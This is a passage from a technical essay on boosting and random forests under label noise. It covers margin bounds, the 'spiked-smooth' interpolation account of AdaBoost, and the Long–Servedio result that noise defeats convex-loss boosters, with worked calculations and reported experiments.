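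Because the noise strikes at random, the mislabelled examples are a random sample of all the examples. A and B estimate the same quantity and differ only by chance. By a standard inequality and a union bound over the base class, there is a 99% probability that no base classifier has A − B above

t = √(ln(100·|H|) / (2η(1 − η)m)).

With a million base classifiers and 20% noise, no vote can have a minimum margin larger than t, which is about 0.076 for 10,000 examples, 0.024 for 100,000 and 0.0076 for a million. These limits are ten to thirteen times lower than those in the table.

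AdaBoost can reach this weighting after one round. If the base class contains the Bayes classifier and the base learner finds it first, its mistakes on the training set are exactly the mislabelled examples. AdaBoost's update always gives the latest classifier's mistakes half the total weight, so in the second round a base classifier can have an edge only by chance.

Schapire and colleagues left open when the weighted errors rise slowly enough for boosting to produce large margins. With random label noise, they rise too quickly. *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability* proves that the weak-learning assumption is equivalent to separability with a margin. On noisy data, this assumption can hold only with an edge that shrinks as the training set grows. Even if every edge were as large as t/2, the 1995 result would guarantee zero training error only after about 3,200 rounds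 for 10,000 examples and 480,000 rounds for a million.

If the base class is finite and fixed, a large enough noisy training set has no margin at all, because no vote can fit every label. The votes over such a class have a finite VC dimension, so with enough examples the training error of every vote comes close to its error on new cases, which is at least η.

### Deep trees keep their margins

The limit t grows with ln|H|, so a large enough base class removes the limit. Trees that fit noisy labels must be very large. Suppose the examples lie along a line, the true label is +1 everywhere, and noise flips 20% of the labels. Two neighbouring examples then have different labels with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, and a tree that fits every label needs a split at each change.

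With 10,000 examples, that is about 3,200 splits. The logarithm of the number of ways to place them is about 6,260. If the base class contains all such trees, the approximate complexity term is 3.4 even for margins of 1, which gives a bound of 340%. More data would not lower the bound, because the number of splits grows in proportion to the number of examples.

A random forest shows the opposite pattern to the votes of simple classifiers. About 63.2% of its trees are trained on any given example and, if fully grown, reproduce its label. This is why forests fit every label, as Wyner and colleagues explained, but it also sets a minimum for the margins. Even if every other tree votes against the example's label, the margin in a large forest is 0.632 − 0.368, or about 0.26. In a forest of 500 trees, this minimum varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

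A mislabelled example has the same minimum margin, about 0.26. If a share p of the trees not trained on an example vote for its given label, its margin is about 0.26 + 0.74p. If p is 0.9 for a correctly labelled example and 0.1 for a mislabelled one, the margins are 0.93 and 0.34. By contrast, with a million simple base classifiers, 10,000 examples and 20% noise, no vote could give every example a margin above 0.076.

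Noisy data can have large margins, but large margins no longer guarantee low error on new cases. If we replace every label with the result of a coin toss, the forest still gives every training example a margin of at least about 0.26, and its error on new cases is 50%. For any θ below that minimum margin, no training example has a margin under θ, so the complexity term alone must cover the error and be at least one half. The complexity term does not depend on the labels, so it is just as large when they are clean.

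This argument extends to larger margins if we consider a single fully grown tree, which is a vote with one member under the theorem. If the tree is trained on the whole training set and no two examples coincide, its margin is 1 on every example, whatever the labels. With random labels, it is wrong on half of new cases. The complexity term must therefore be at least one half for every θ below 1 when the base class contains all fully grown trees. This applies to any method that votes over such a class, including AdaBoost.

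In some forests every tree fits the whole training set, and the trees differ only in their randomly placed splits. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra discuss a forest of this kind, similar to the existing method PERT. When two neighbouring points on a line have different labels, each tree splits at a random position between them. The average of infinitely many such trees is a straight line from one label to the other.

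All the trees agree at the training points, so every margin is 1 and the forest fits the training labels exactly. Between a correctly labelled point and a mislabelled neighbour, the forest's average vote crosses zero halfway, so the forest predicts the label of the nearest training point, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule does. In the example with 20% noise, it is wrong on about 32% of new cases, compared with a Bayes error of 20%. Random labels would also produce margins of 1, so the margins contain no information about the error.

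Belkin, Hsu and Mitra are more careful about the general point than in their remark about missing margins. They write that a class rich enough to fit noisy labels generally has a complexity that grows quickly with the number of training examples. They leave open whether some other complexity-based bound could handle this.

### Giving up on the mislabelled examples

The best defence of the theory is that the 1998 bound allows some margins to be small. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, notes that getting every margin above θ is often not the best way to lower the bound. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, describe the examples left below θ as ones on which we "give up". Each adds 1/m to the bound, however far below θ its margin is.

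If only the mislabelled examples have margins of θ or less, the bound is about the noise rate η plus the complexity term. No classifier can have an error below η, the Bayes error, so the complexity term limits the excess error. The bound tends to η as the sample grows, as a good guarantee should. For a million base classifiers, 20% noise and θ = 1/4, it is about 43% with 100,000 examples, 28% with a million and 23% with ten million.

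A bound of this form is also close to the best possible, as the results in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* show. Label noise alone therefore does not defeat margin theory. For this defence to work, though, the vote must have large margins on the correctly labelled examples, and the comparison of A and B shows what that costs. For every vote over the base class,

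(average margin of the correctly labelled examples) + (average margin of the mislabelled examples) ≤ 2t,

because the left side is the average of 2(A − B) over the members of the vote. With a million base classifiers, 20% noise and 100,000 examples, 2t is about 0.05. If the correctly labelled examples have an average margin of 0.25, the mislabelled ones must average about −0.20 or less, so the vote gets at least a fifth of them wrong. If the vote fits every label instead, the average margin of the correctly labelled examples is below 0.05.

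A richer base class raises t, and so allows larger margins, but this does not solve the problem because the complexity term rises too. When a vote fits every label and all the correctly labelled examples have margins above θ, θ must be less than 2t. Substituting this limit into the ratio r = ln|H| / (θ²m) cancels m and nearly cancels ln|H|. With 20% noise and a million or more base classifiers, r is at least about 0.06, regardless of the number of examples. The 1998 complexity term, √(2r ln m), is then above 1 for any training set of 10,000 or more examples. The newer bounds have smaller logarithmic factors, but they too can approach η only if r shrinks.

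Giving up on the mislabelled examples therefore rescues the theory for votes that get many of them wrong, but not for votes that fit them, which are the ones Belkin, Hsu and Mitra had in mind. But the amount of noise matters. With 1% noise and 10,000 examples, the same calculation does not rule out a bound as low as 27%. *Fit without fear* (2021) also accepts that bounds of this kind can be informative for classifiers that fit every label, provided the Bayes error is small.

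### Why AdaBoost does not give up

Whether the defence applies to boosting depends on which vote AdaBoost finds. Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested this on artificial data designed by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio. Each example has 21 features with values of −1 or +1, the base classifiers are single features, and an equal vote of all 21 always gives the true label. In one version of the data, this vote is the kind the defence needs, with a margin of at least 5/21, or about 0.24, on every correctly labelled example and at most −0.24 on every mislabelled one.

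The experiment used 1,600 training examples and 200 rounds of boosting, and measured error against the true labels of new cases. With 20% noise, AdaBoost's vote was wrong on 6% of the new cases. BrownBoost, which Freund designed to stop fitting examples that it repeatedly misclassifies, was wrong on 2%. In a harder version of the data, where the equal vote's smallest margin on correctly labelled examples is only 1/21, AdaBoost's error was 23% and BrownBoost's was 3%. A good vote with the right margins existed in both versions, but AdaBoost moved away from it.

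The exponential loss and the bound penalise small margins differently. In the bound, an example with a margin of −1 is penalised no more than one just below θ. In AdaBoost, an example's weight grows exponentially as its margin falls. If the equal vote has a total weight of 5, a mislabelled example with margin −1 has nearly 500 times the weight of a correctly labelled one with margin 0.24. Freund notes that there is no upper limit on the weight AdaBoost can put on mislabelled examples. His algorithm, RobustBoost, is designed instead to minimise the share of examples with margins of θ or less, in line with the bound.

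The effect of these weights depends on the base class. Single features cannot isolate a mislabelled example, so when AdaBoost raises that example's margin, it lowers many others. With deep trees, which can isolate the example, AdaBoost fits the wrong label without lowering the other margins much. The margin distribution may look favourable, but the complexity term for such trees is too large for the bound to be informative.

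A classifier can predict well even when its margin bound is useless. In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2021) studied the maximum-margin linear classifier, with margins relative to the 2-norm, on data with far more features than examples. They proved that it can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still have an error close to the noise rate. They call margin bounds "not an obvious answer" to why this works.

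With so many features, the m training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. The largest possible minimum margin θ, measured as a fraction of their length, is then about 1/√m, whatever their labels. The ratio 1/(θ²m), which takes the place of r in bounds for linear classifiers, is therefore about 1 for clean, noisy and random labels alike. Chatterji and Long attribute the low error to the many features unrelated to the class. The classifier uses these features to fit the mislabelled training examples, which hardly affects its predictions on new cases.

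## What did Wyner and colleagues find in boosted trees trained on mislabelled data?

An ensemble that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones, so it can predict well only if each wrong label affects few new cases. Wyner and colleagues argue that AdaBoost with deep trees limits the effect of wrong labels in the same way as a random forest, by averaging many classifiers that each fit every label. They claim that such methods work "not in spite, but because of interpolation". They call this mechanism a conjecture in their abstract and support it with simulations rather than a theorem.

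Wyner and colleagues call the resulting fit "spiked-smooth", a term they don't formally define. The fit is spiked because the prediction flips in a tiny region around a mislabelled point, and smooth because averaging steadies the prediction everywhere else. Logistic regression is their example of a fit without this property. It divides the cases with a single flat boundary, so one mislabelled point can shift the whole boundary and change predictions far from that point.

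### How much room a wrong label takes up

Wyner and colleagues illustrate the idea with the noisy square described earlier, where the Bayes classifier predicts +1 everywhere. The square holds 20 training points, no two in the same row or column, and five are labelled −1. Standard tree programs split halfway between neighbouring training values, which cuts the square into 20 × 20 = 400 cells with one prediction each. Three hypothetical classifiers fit all 20 labels but differ greatly in how much of the square they get wrong.

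- The first predicts −1 only in the five cells that contain a negative point. It disagrees with the Bayes classifier on 5 of 400 cells, or 1.25%.
- The second uses only the horizontal position, so each negative point claims a whole column. It disagrees on 25% of the square.
- The third is a vote of stumps, which adds a score for the column to a score for the row. It predicts −1 wherever the column of one negative point crosses the row of another, which makes 25 cells, or 6.25%.

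With n points and d features, there are n^d cells. If a share 1 − p of the labels is negative, the first kind of classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a share (1 − p)n/n^d of the space. For two or more features, this share tends to zero as n grows, so a classifier can fit every label and still be consistent. With one feature, the share stays at 1 − p because the wrong region has no second direction in which to shrink. For boosted stumps, Wyner and colleagues give a lower limit of (1 − p)^d · (1 − 1/d)^d, which is about 1.6% in this example however large the training set is.

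The drawings show that harmless fits exist, but not that AdaBoost finds them. Wyner and colleagues investigate whether it does by splitting a boosted vote into parts.

### One boosted vote as ten shorter ones

A random forest is an average of overfitted trees by design. AdaBoost looks different, because each tree depends on the ones before it. But a vote of 1,000 trees is a sum, so one can group its terms into ten blocks of 100:

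F(x) = h¹(x) + h²(x) + … + h¹⁰(x)

Each block is itself a weighted vote. The first is AdaBoost stopped after 100 rounds. The second is what AdaBoost builds in 100 rounds starting from the example weights at the end of the first block, and so on. In a simulation with 20 features, each of the ten blocks fitted every training label by itself. The full vote was therefore an average of ten classifiers that had all fitted the same wrong labels.

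Wyner and colleagues expect that, in general, each block will fit every training label if it is long enough, and a sufficient length follows from the weight updates. Suppose a block starts with example weights D(i) and produces the vote h. By the argument for Theorem 5, the sum of D(i)·exp(−yᵢh(xᵢ)) over the training set equals the product of the factors Zₜ from the block's rounds. Each example the block misclassifies contributes at least D(i) to this sum, so the block must fit every label once the product falls below the smallest starting weight. Later blocks may need more rounds for this guarantee, because examples with large margins start them with very small weights.

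All ten blocks are wrong at a mislabelled training point and in a region around it, but the shape of that region differs from block to block. The average of the blocks is wrong only where enough of these regions overlap. Breiman had already suspected that AdaBoost behaves like a random forest in its later rounds, and Wyner and colleagues call AdaBoost a "random" forest of forests.

### Simulations with known noise

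In simulated data the Bayes classifier is known, so we can measure how often a fitted classifier disagrees with it. Wyner and colleagues boosted trees with up to 256 leaves. In two of their problems the features carry no information. Each label has a 20% chance of being the rarer one, so the Bayes classifier always predicts the more common one. The table shows the share of new cases on which each method disagreed with the Bayes classifier.

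| Problem | One-nearest-neighbour | AdaBoost | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 features, 400 examples | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| 20 features, 5,000 examples | about 20% | 0.08% | 0.01% |

AdaBoost ran for 100 rounds in the first problem and 1,000 in the second. With a noise rate of 20%, each percentage point of disagreement with the Bayes rule adds 0.6 points to the error on new noisy cases. AdaBoost's error was therefore about 28% in the first problem, against a Bayes error of 20%, and about 0.05 points above the Bayes error in the second.

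On the larger problem, AdaBoost's disagreement peaked at 14.33% in round 9, then fell to 1.75% by round 100 and 0.08% by round 1,000. Wyner and colleagues also placed a new test point 0.1 away from each of the 1,000 mislabelled training points. This is very close in a 20-dimensional unit cube, where two random points are typically about 1.8 apart. One-nearest-neighbour was wrong at all 1,000 test points. AdaBoost's error at these points kept falling with more rounds, even after its error on ordinary test points was almost zero.

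A problem without signal favours any method that smooths heavily, and Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that a pruned tree, cut back to a few leaves, would match the Bayes classifier on such a problem. They therefore added a problem in which the likely label inside a circle differs from the likely label outside it, with 10% noise and 1,000 training examples. AdaBoost and a random forest each had an error of about 13%, compared with 18% for a pruned tree and 20% for one-nearest-neighbour. The pruned tree was too simple to approximate the circle, and one-nearest-neighbour fitted too much of the noise.

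In a third setting, with five features, 400 examples and 20% noise, the label depends on whether the first two features add up to more than 1. AdaBoost fitted every label after about 10 rounds. Its average disagreement with the Bayes classifier over 200 repetitions fell from 19% at round 10 to 15% at round 100. In one run, shown in detail, it fell from 162 to 118 cases per 1,000.

Averaging helps less when the blocks make the same mistakes. If each of the ten blocks in that run had independently disagreed with the Bayes classifier on 16% of cases, their majority would have disagreed with it on only about 1%. Most of the errors were therefore shared. Wyner and colleagues measured how strongly the blocks' successes and failures were correlated.

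| Method | Blocks | Range of correlations | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaBoost | 10 blocks of 10 trees | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 25 blocks of 20 trees | 0.75 to 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Bagging | 10 blocks of 100 trees | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.92 |

They take this as a sign that AdaBoost makes its blocks more diverse, which would make averaging more effective. But the comparison is uneven because the blocks differ in size. A vote of 100 bagged trees is close to the vote of infinitely many, so two such votes will make nearly the same mistakes. Some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.92 must come from the difference in block size, and the table doesn't show how much.

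Wyner and colleagues also compared boosted stumps with boosted deep trees on the same five-feature problem. After 250 rounds in a single run, the stumps disagreed with the Bayes classifier on 141 of 1,000 cases, and the deep trees disagreed with it on 116. The stumps' error began to rise after about 25 rounds, although they never fitted all the training labels. Wyner and colleagues report the same pattern in repeated runs and attribute it to the shape of the fits, since stumps cannot change a prediction around one point without changing it along a whole strip.

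### Flipped labels in real data

In most real data sets, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so Wyner and colleagues flipped some themselves. Their main example has 5,404 recorded vowels, each described by five features and labelled as nasal or oral. They trained on 70% of the vowels, first with the original labels and then with 100 of them flipped.

| Method | Test error, original labels | Test error, 100 flipped | Increase |
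| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaBoost, 1,000 rounds | 9.0% | 10.2% | 1.2 points |
| Random forest | 9.4% | 10.0% | 0.6 points |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 10.5% | 12.6% | 2.1 points |

The last increase is about what we would expect from a simple calculation. The flips affect 2.6% of the training labels. One-nearest-neighbour passes each flipped label on to the new cases nearest to it, which usually turns a correct answer into a wrong one but occasionally does the reverse. With an original error of 10.5%, this should add 2.6 × (1 − 2 × 0.105), or about 2.1 percentage points. AdaBoost's error rose by more than half as much as one-nearest-neighbour's, so its spikes around the flipped labels in these data were smaller than nearest-neighbour regions but far from negligible.

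More rounds of boosting shrank the regions around mislabelled points where AdaBoost predicted the flipped label. Wyner and colleagues drew small boxes around points with flipped labels and tracked the share of each box that AdaBoost classified by the original label. In the two boxes they plot, this share rose with the number of rounds, while AdaBoost still fit the flipped label at the centre.

They also flipped 5% of the training labels in five smaller data sets from the public UCI repository and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows the increase in test error in percentage points.

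| Data set | One-nearest-neighbour | AdaBoost | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2.29 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| German credit | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Haberman | 1.55 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Pima | 1.75 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Voting | 2.71 | 1.63 | 0.30 |

AdaBoost's error rose less than one-nearest-neighbour's on all five data sets, although the difference on German credit was not statistically significant. Its error could still be high. On Haberman, it misclassified 34.2% of test cases even when trained on the original labels. The 5% noise rate was also low, and in other experiments, with more noise or different data, label noise greatly increased AdaBoost's error.

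### Evidence against the exponential-loss view

The work grew out of an earlier dispute about a different explanation of boosting. In 2000, Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described AdaBoost as a stepwise minimisation of the exponential loss. Many statisticians concluded that boosting on noisy data should use small trees and stop early, guided by the loss on held-out data. Mease and Wyner tested this advice in simulations in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (2008).

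Their first problem had 200 training examples, 10% noise and 20 features, only five of which mattered. The Bayes classifier adds up those five, so a vote of stumps should suit it well. After 1,000 rounds, however, trees with eight leaves had a lower error than stumps in 96 of 100 repetitions, by 3.1 points on average. Without noise, stumps did better in 81 of 100, by 0.9 points. The noise therefore favoured the larger trees, contrary to the advice.

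The held-out loss was also a poor guide to classification error. For the eight-leaf trees, it grew exponentially throughout the 1,000 rounds while the classification error fell. A rule that stops training when the loss starts to rise would have stopped it after one round. The loss can rise while the error falls because it depends on the size of the unscaled vote, which keeps growing. Each misclassified new case therefore adds more to the loss each round, even if the number of such cases is shrinking.

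Wyner and colleagues boosted 256-leaf trees for 1,000 rounds on 5,000 examples with 20 features, no signal and 20% noise. The boosted vote fitted every wrong label, but its average error was 20.0%, equal to the Bayes error. The first tree alone had an error 1.2 points higher, so the vote overfitted less than that tree did.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani replied that stumps do best in the first problem if one multiplies each vote weight by 0.1, a technique called shrinkage. Mease and Wyner answered that these stumps overfit, and keep their advantage only if boosting stops before about round 600. The simulations show that AdaBoost with larger trees can do well on noisy data without tuning, but not that it beats a carefully tuned alternative.

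A variant of AdaBoost tests the loss view more sharply. It doubles every vote weight, as Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle explain in a reply published with Mease and Wyner's paper. A step of 2α multiplies the exponential loss by (1 − ε)·exp(−2α) + ε·exp(2α). With AdaBoost's α, this equals ε + (1 − ε) = 1, so the loss never falls. According to Wyner and colleagues, the variant still performed much like AdaBoost on simulated data.

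The result also poses a problem for both of the other explanations. The loss, which is the average of exp(−yF(x)) over the training set, starts at 1 and stays there. If every example had a positive margin, every term would be below 1, and so would the average. The variant therefore always has at least one training example with a margin of zero or less. It predicted well without a positive minimum margin and without strictly fitting every label.

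### Does fitting every label help?

The simulations support the claim that fitting every label can be harmless. Testing the stronger claim, that AdaBoost works because it fits every label, requires a comparison with methods that average but do not fit every label. One-nearest-neighbour is a weak baseline for this test because it fits every label and does no averaging.

In the problem with two features, 20% noise and no signal, a five-nearest-neighbour rule errs when at least three of the five labels are wrong, which happens at about 5.8% of points. This is close to the random forest's 6% and below AdaBoost's 13%. With 15 neighbours, the error is about 0.4%. Neither nearest-neighbour rule fits every training label. The low error in this problem comes from averaging, and fitting the wrong labels adds only a little error.

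*Randomization as Regularization* (2019), by Mentch and Zhou, raises two related objections. The explanation seems to apply equally well to bagging, so it does little to explain why random forests do better. Random forests also succeed at predicting numbers, where they almost never reproduce the training values because, with bootstrap samples, the prediction at a training point blends that point's own value with others. Mentch and Zhou instead attribute the success of forests to the random choice of features, which limits how closely the forest can follow the training data.

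The spiked-smooth account also depends on having enough dimensions for the spikes to shrink. Bickel and Ritov (2008), in *Response to Mease and Wyner, Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View*, placed 500 training points on five concentric circles in a plane. AdaBoost's error fell at first but began to rise after some tens of rounds. After 800 rounds, AdaBoost was only slightly better than one-nearest-neighbour. Points on a circle have neighbours only along the curve, much as in the one-feature case, where a wrong region cannot shrink. When Bickel and Ritov added eight irrelevant features, running AdaBoost for a long time worked as well as stopping it early. This surprised them, but the account would suggest it, because the extra features let trees isolate a mislabelled point more tightly.

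### Measuring the smoothing

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, supplied the quantity that Wyner and colleagues had left undefined. They use the fact that a tree that predicts by averaging gives each new case x a weighted average of the n training labels, with weights s₁(x), …, sₙ(x). An average of such trees has the same form. They measure the roughness of the fit by its effective number of parameters,

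p = n × (average over cases x of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²).

If the prediction copies a single training label, one weight is 1 and p = n. If it averages k labels equally, p = n/k, so n/p works as an effective number of neighbours. Two fully grown trees can put a new case in leaves with different training examples. Averaging the trees then gives each example's label a weight of ½, and p falls to n/2. At a training point, both trees copy that point's own label, so p stays at n.

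A fit is spiked-smooth in this sense if p is higher at training points than at new ones. Curth and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 500 training examples and numerical outcomes. For forests of fully grown trees built without bootstrap samples, p was 500 at the training points however many trees they used. At new points, p fell as they added trees and fell further when they made the trees more random. These results confirm the behaviour that Wyner and colleagues had conjectured, at least for forests.

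Other results in the same paper suggest that interpolation plays a smaller role. Trees limited to 50, 100 or 200 leaves could not reproduce all 500 training values, yet forests of them also showed a gap between training points and new points, though a smaller one. Forests with 100, 200 and 500 leaves per tree had almost the same test error, although their training errors differed widely. Forests also beat single trees on new cases when the data contained no noise, so averaging must do more than reduce the influence of wrong values. Curth and colleagues conclude that spiked-smooth fits are a special case of the smoothing effect that Mentch and Zhou attribute to randomness in how the trees are built.

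Their results for boosting are less favourable to Wyner and colleagues. In gradient boosting with small steps, the gap widened as they added trees, but p also rose at new points, though more slowly than at training points. Later rounds made the whole fit rougher, whereas Wyner and colleagues describe them as smoothing it. AdaBoost may differ, because with deep trees it fits every label within a few rounds and has hundreds left for averaging, while gradient boosting with small steps fits the training data gradually. The measure as defined also doesn't cover AdaBoost's trees, which vote rather than average.

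### Are averaging and growing margins the same process?

In AdaBoost, averaging and margin growth are closely linked because an example's margin in the full vote is the weighted average of its margins in the blocks. Suppose two blocks have equal weight, and example A has margins of 0.05 and 0.35 in them while example B has 0.35 and 0.05. The minimum margin is 0.05 in each block but 0.20 in the combined vote. Averaging blocks that have low margins on different examples therefore raises the smallest margins, as margin theory says AdaBoost should. Margin theory describes the vote at the training points, while the averaging account describes it between those points.

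Wyner and colleagues offer an alternative to margin theory but don't test margin theory directly, because they report no margin distributions for their noisy simulations. Kristin Bennett provided some evidence in a reply to Mease and Wyner, tracking the minimum margin in single runs of their experiments. With 10% noise, larger trees had larger minimum margins and lower test error, as margin theory would suggest. Without noise, larger trees again had larger margins, but stumps predicted as well or better. Bennett concluded that adding margins to the view of boosting as loss minimisation "is not enough either".

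In another reply, Freund and Schapire read the noisy result as support for their theory. Larger trees are more complex, which should increase error, but their larger margins can more than compensate. This reasoning fits either outcome, since it can credit larger margins if trees do better and lower complexity if stumps do. Only the numerical bound could be used to predict which will do better, and with 200 examples it is uninformative. Its complexity term is roughly 1.4 even for stumps with every margin above one half, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

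The bound is also uninformative on Wyner and colleagues' 20-feature problem, whatever the margins were. A tree with 256 leaves has 255 tests, and the feature choices alone make ln|H| at least 764. With 5,000 examples and every margin equal to 1, the complexity term would still be about 1.6, which exceeds any possible error rate. AdaBoost's actual error was within a tenth of a point of the Bayes error. The missing margin distributions would not have made the bound informative, but they could have shown whether the margins and the accuracy rose together.

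Forests of fully grown trees separate the effect of margins from the effect of averaging more cleanly than AdaBoost does. If every tree fits the whole training set, every margin is 1 however many trees there are, so margins cannot explain any improvement from adding trees. In the experiments of Curth and colleagues, such forests still predicted new cases better than single trees did. The trees in those experiments predicted numbers, but the same reasoning applies when trees vote on labels. AdaBoost's trees have to make some mistakes, because a tree with no weighted error would get an infinite vote weight. Its margins can therefore grow while the averaging proceeds.

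## When does label noise harm boosting?

AdaBoost performed well with wrong labels in many of Wyner and colleagues' simulations, but earlier experimenters had often found the opposite. In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (2000) compared boosting, bagging and randomisation, all using C4.5 trees. Randomisation makes some of C4.5's internal choices at random. Boosting was the most accurate with little or no label noise. With substantial noise, bagging was much better than boosting and sometimes better than randomisation. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) also reports that bagging is more resilient to noise than boosting.

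### How wrong labels take over the vote

AdaBoost's exponential loss puts very large weights on mislabelled examples. Freund compares it with LogitBoost, which uses the loss ln(1 + exp(−yF(x))) instead. When the unscaled vote F(x) is wrong by 10, so that yF(x) = −10, the exponential loss is about 22,000 and LogitBoost's is about 10. Freund therefore expects LogitBoost to be much more robust to label noise, though not immune to it.

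Gunnar Rätsch, Takashi Onoda and Klaus-Robert Müller proposed soft margins for AdaBoost in 2001. A soft margin lets an example fall short of a target margin, with a penalty that grows with the shortfall. Suppose that raising one mislabelled example's margin by 0.3 would lower the margins of 50 other examples by 0.05 each, and that all of them are below the target. The total shortfall would rise by 2.2, so a soft-margin method would not make the change. AdaBoost would make it if the mislabelled example had more than about eight times the weight of each of the others.

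In *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*, Mason, Bartlett and colleagues took their loss from a margin bound. Their algorithm, DOOM II, minimises the average of 1 − tanh(λ × margin), where λ sets the steepness. This loss is nearly flat for very negative margins. With λ = 5, raising an example's margin from −1 to −0.5 lowers its loss by only 0.013, while raising it from −0.1 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.92. The algorithm therefore gives little weight to badly misclassified examples.

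"Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent" compares DOOM II with AdaBoost, using decision stumps on nine data sets with various amounts of label noise. DOOM II usually had a lower test error, and the gap was larger when labels were noisy. The margin distributions show that AdaBoost did worse because it gave up a good deal of margin on correctly classified examples to raise the negative margins, whereas DOOM II did not.

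They also tracked AdaBoost for 10,000 rounds on two small data sets. Its test error reached its minimum at almost the same point as the DOOM II loss, so a loss based on margins could indicate when AdaBoost would start to overfit. This supports margin theory, at least for votes of stumps, although the evidence comes from only two data sets and the steepness of the loss can be adjusted.

### Four examples that defeat a convex loss

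LogitBoost's loss grows more slowly than AdaBoost's, but both are convex, so the penalty for a mistake never levels off as the mistake gets worse. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that this is enough to make boosting fail on some data. Their theorem covers every smooth convex loss that never rises as yF(x) grows, slopes downward at zero and tends to zero for large yF(x). AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, an AdaBoost variant with a gentler penalty for mistakes, all use such losses.

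The construction needs only two base classifiers, which output numbers between −1 and 1 rather than votes of ±1. Each example is a point (x₁, x₂); the first classifier outputs x₁ and the second outputs x₂. There are four training examples, two of them identical, and all have the label +1. The table gives a numerical version for the exponential loss and 10% noise.

| Example | Copies | Position | Vote that minimises the noisy loss |
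| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-margin example | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.27 |
| Puller | 1 | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.57 |
| Penaliser | 2 | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.04 |

Without label noise, the first base classifier alone classifies all four examples correctly, with a minimum margin of 0.05. Adding noise harms boosting on this problem.

1. *Add the noise.* With 10% noise, each example appears nine times with the label +1 for every time it appears with −1. If the unscaled vote on an example is F, its loss is proportional to 9·exp(−F) + exp(F), which is smallest at F = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.
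2. *Try the good classifier.* To bring the three small-margin examples up to 1.10, the first base classifier would need a vote weight of 22. The vote on the large-margin example would then also be 22, and the loss on its flipped copy would be about 3.5 billion.
3. *Use the other classifier instead.* The booster has to keep the first weight low, so it raises the puller with the second base classifier. Each unit of that weight adds 0.25 to the vote on the puller and takes only 0.05 from each penaliser.
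4. *Go too far.* The loss is smallest when the weights are about 1.27 and 2.01. The vote on both penalisers is then slightly negative, so the classifier is wrong on two of the four examples.

The average loss of this vote is 0.84. The first base classifier alone can get no lower than 0.87, although it makes no mistakes on the clean labels. The booster has minimised its loss correctly, but its predictions are no better than chance.

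Long and Servedio show that for any loss of this type, and any noise rate between zero and one half, some spacing of the points produces the same failure. Stopping early does not help, because rotating the points can make the vote with the lowest loss use only one of the two base classifiers. The booster then reaches that vote in its first round and stays there.

A limit on the total vote weight, a common form of regularisation, also fails. The counterexample has two positive examples, at (2s, −s) and (−s, 2s), with slightly more weight on the first. An equal vote of the two base classifiers gets both right. But if s is so small that even the largest allowed weights keep the vote on each example close to zero, the loss is almost a straight line over the range of possible votes. Enlarging a margin that is already positive then reduces the loss about as much as correcting a mistake, so the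 booster puts all its vote weight on the first base classifier and gets the second example wrong. The proof assumes the limit is fixed before the booster sees the data.

The examples in the theorem depend on the loss and the noise rate. The theorem does not prove that noise makes these boosters fail on every data set, or settle whether they tolerate noise below some rate that depends on the available margin.

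The effect can also occur when the base classifiers output only ±1. Long and Servedio also designed the 21-feature data mentioned earlier, in which every feature is ±1 and an equal vote of all 21 always gives the true label. In a quarter of the examples, all 21 features are right. In another quarter, the pullers, only the first 11 are right. In the remaining half, the penalisers, five of the first 11 and six of the last ten are right. A booster that gives more weight to the first 11 features increases the pullers' margins, but a vote of those 11 alone is wrong on every penaliser.

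They generated 100 such data sets of 4,000 examples with 10% noise and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, although the equal vote would have been wrong on at most about 10% of the labels. These results are consistent with the margin theorems. A vote has no positive margin on the examples it gets wrong, so if it is wrong on a third of its training examples, the bound on its test error is at least 33%.

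### Is the loss or the vote to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that critics drew the wrong lesson from this theorem. Their booster, ModaBoost, can minimise the same convex losses over several kinds of classifier. It fails on the four examples, as the theorem implies, when it learns a weighted vote of the two coordinates, but it finds the Bayes classifier at any noise rate below one half when it learns a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule. The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), attributes the failure to linear separators rather than to the loss or the algorithm.

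A tree can set its prediction separately in each leaf. If a share p of the examples in a leaf are positive and noise flips each label with probability η, the expected share afterwards is η + (1 − 2η)p. With 20% noise, 70% becomes 62%, so the majority in the leaf does not change. A weighted vote cannot set its value separately for each example, because changing a weight to raise the vote on one example also changes the vote on others. In the worked example, a classifier that could give every example its ideal value of 1.10 would have an average loss of 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the best weighted vote.

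Long and Servedio had made much the same point. A rich enough class can contain a classifier whose predictions are equally uncertain everywhere, so that all its mistakes incur the same loss. With a linear vote, there is a tradeoff between making many mistakes with low loss and a few with high loss.

The reply is right about the cause, but the test is easy. All four examples have the same true label, so a tree with a single leaf solves the problem. A vote would solve it too if its base classifiers included one that always outputs +1. This shortcut fails on the 21-feature data, where half of the labels are negative, but Mansour and colleagues' experiments did not use those data.

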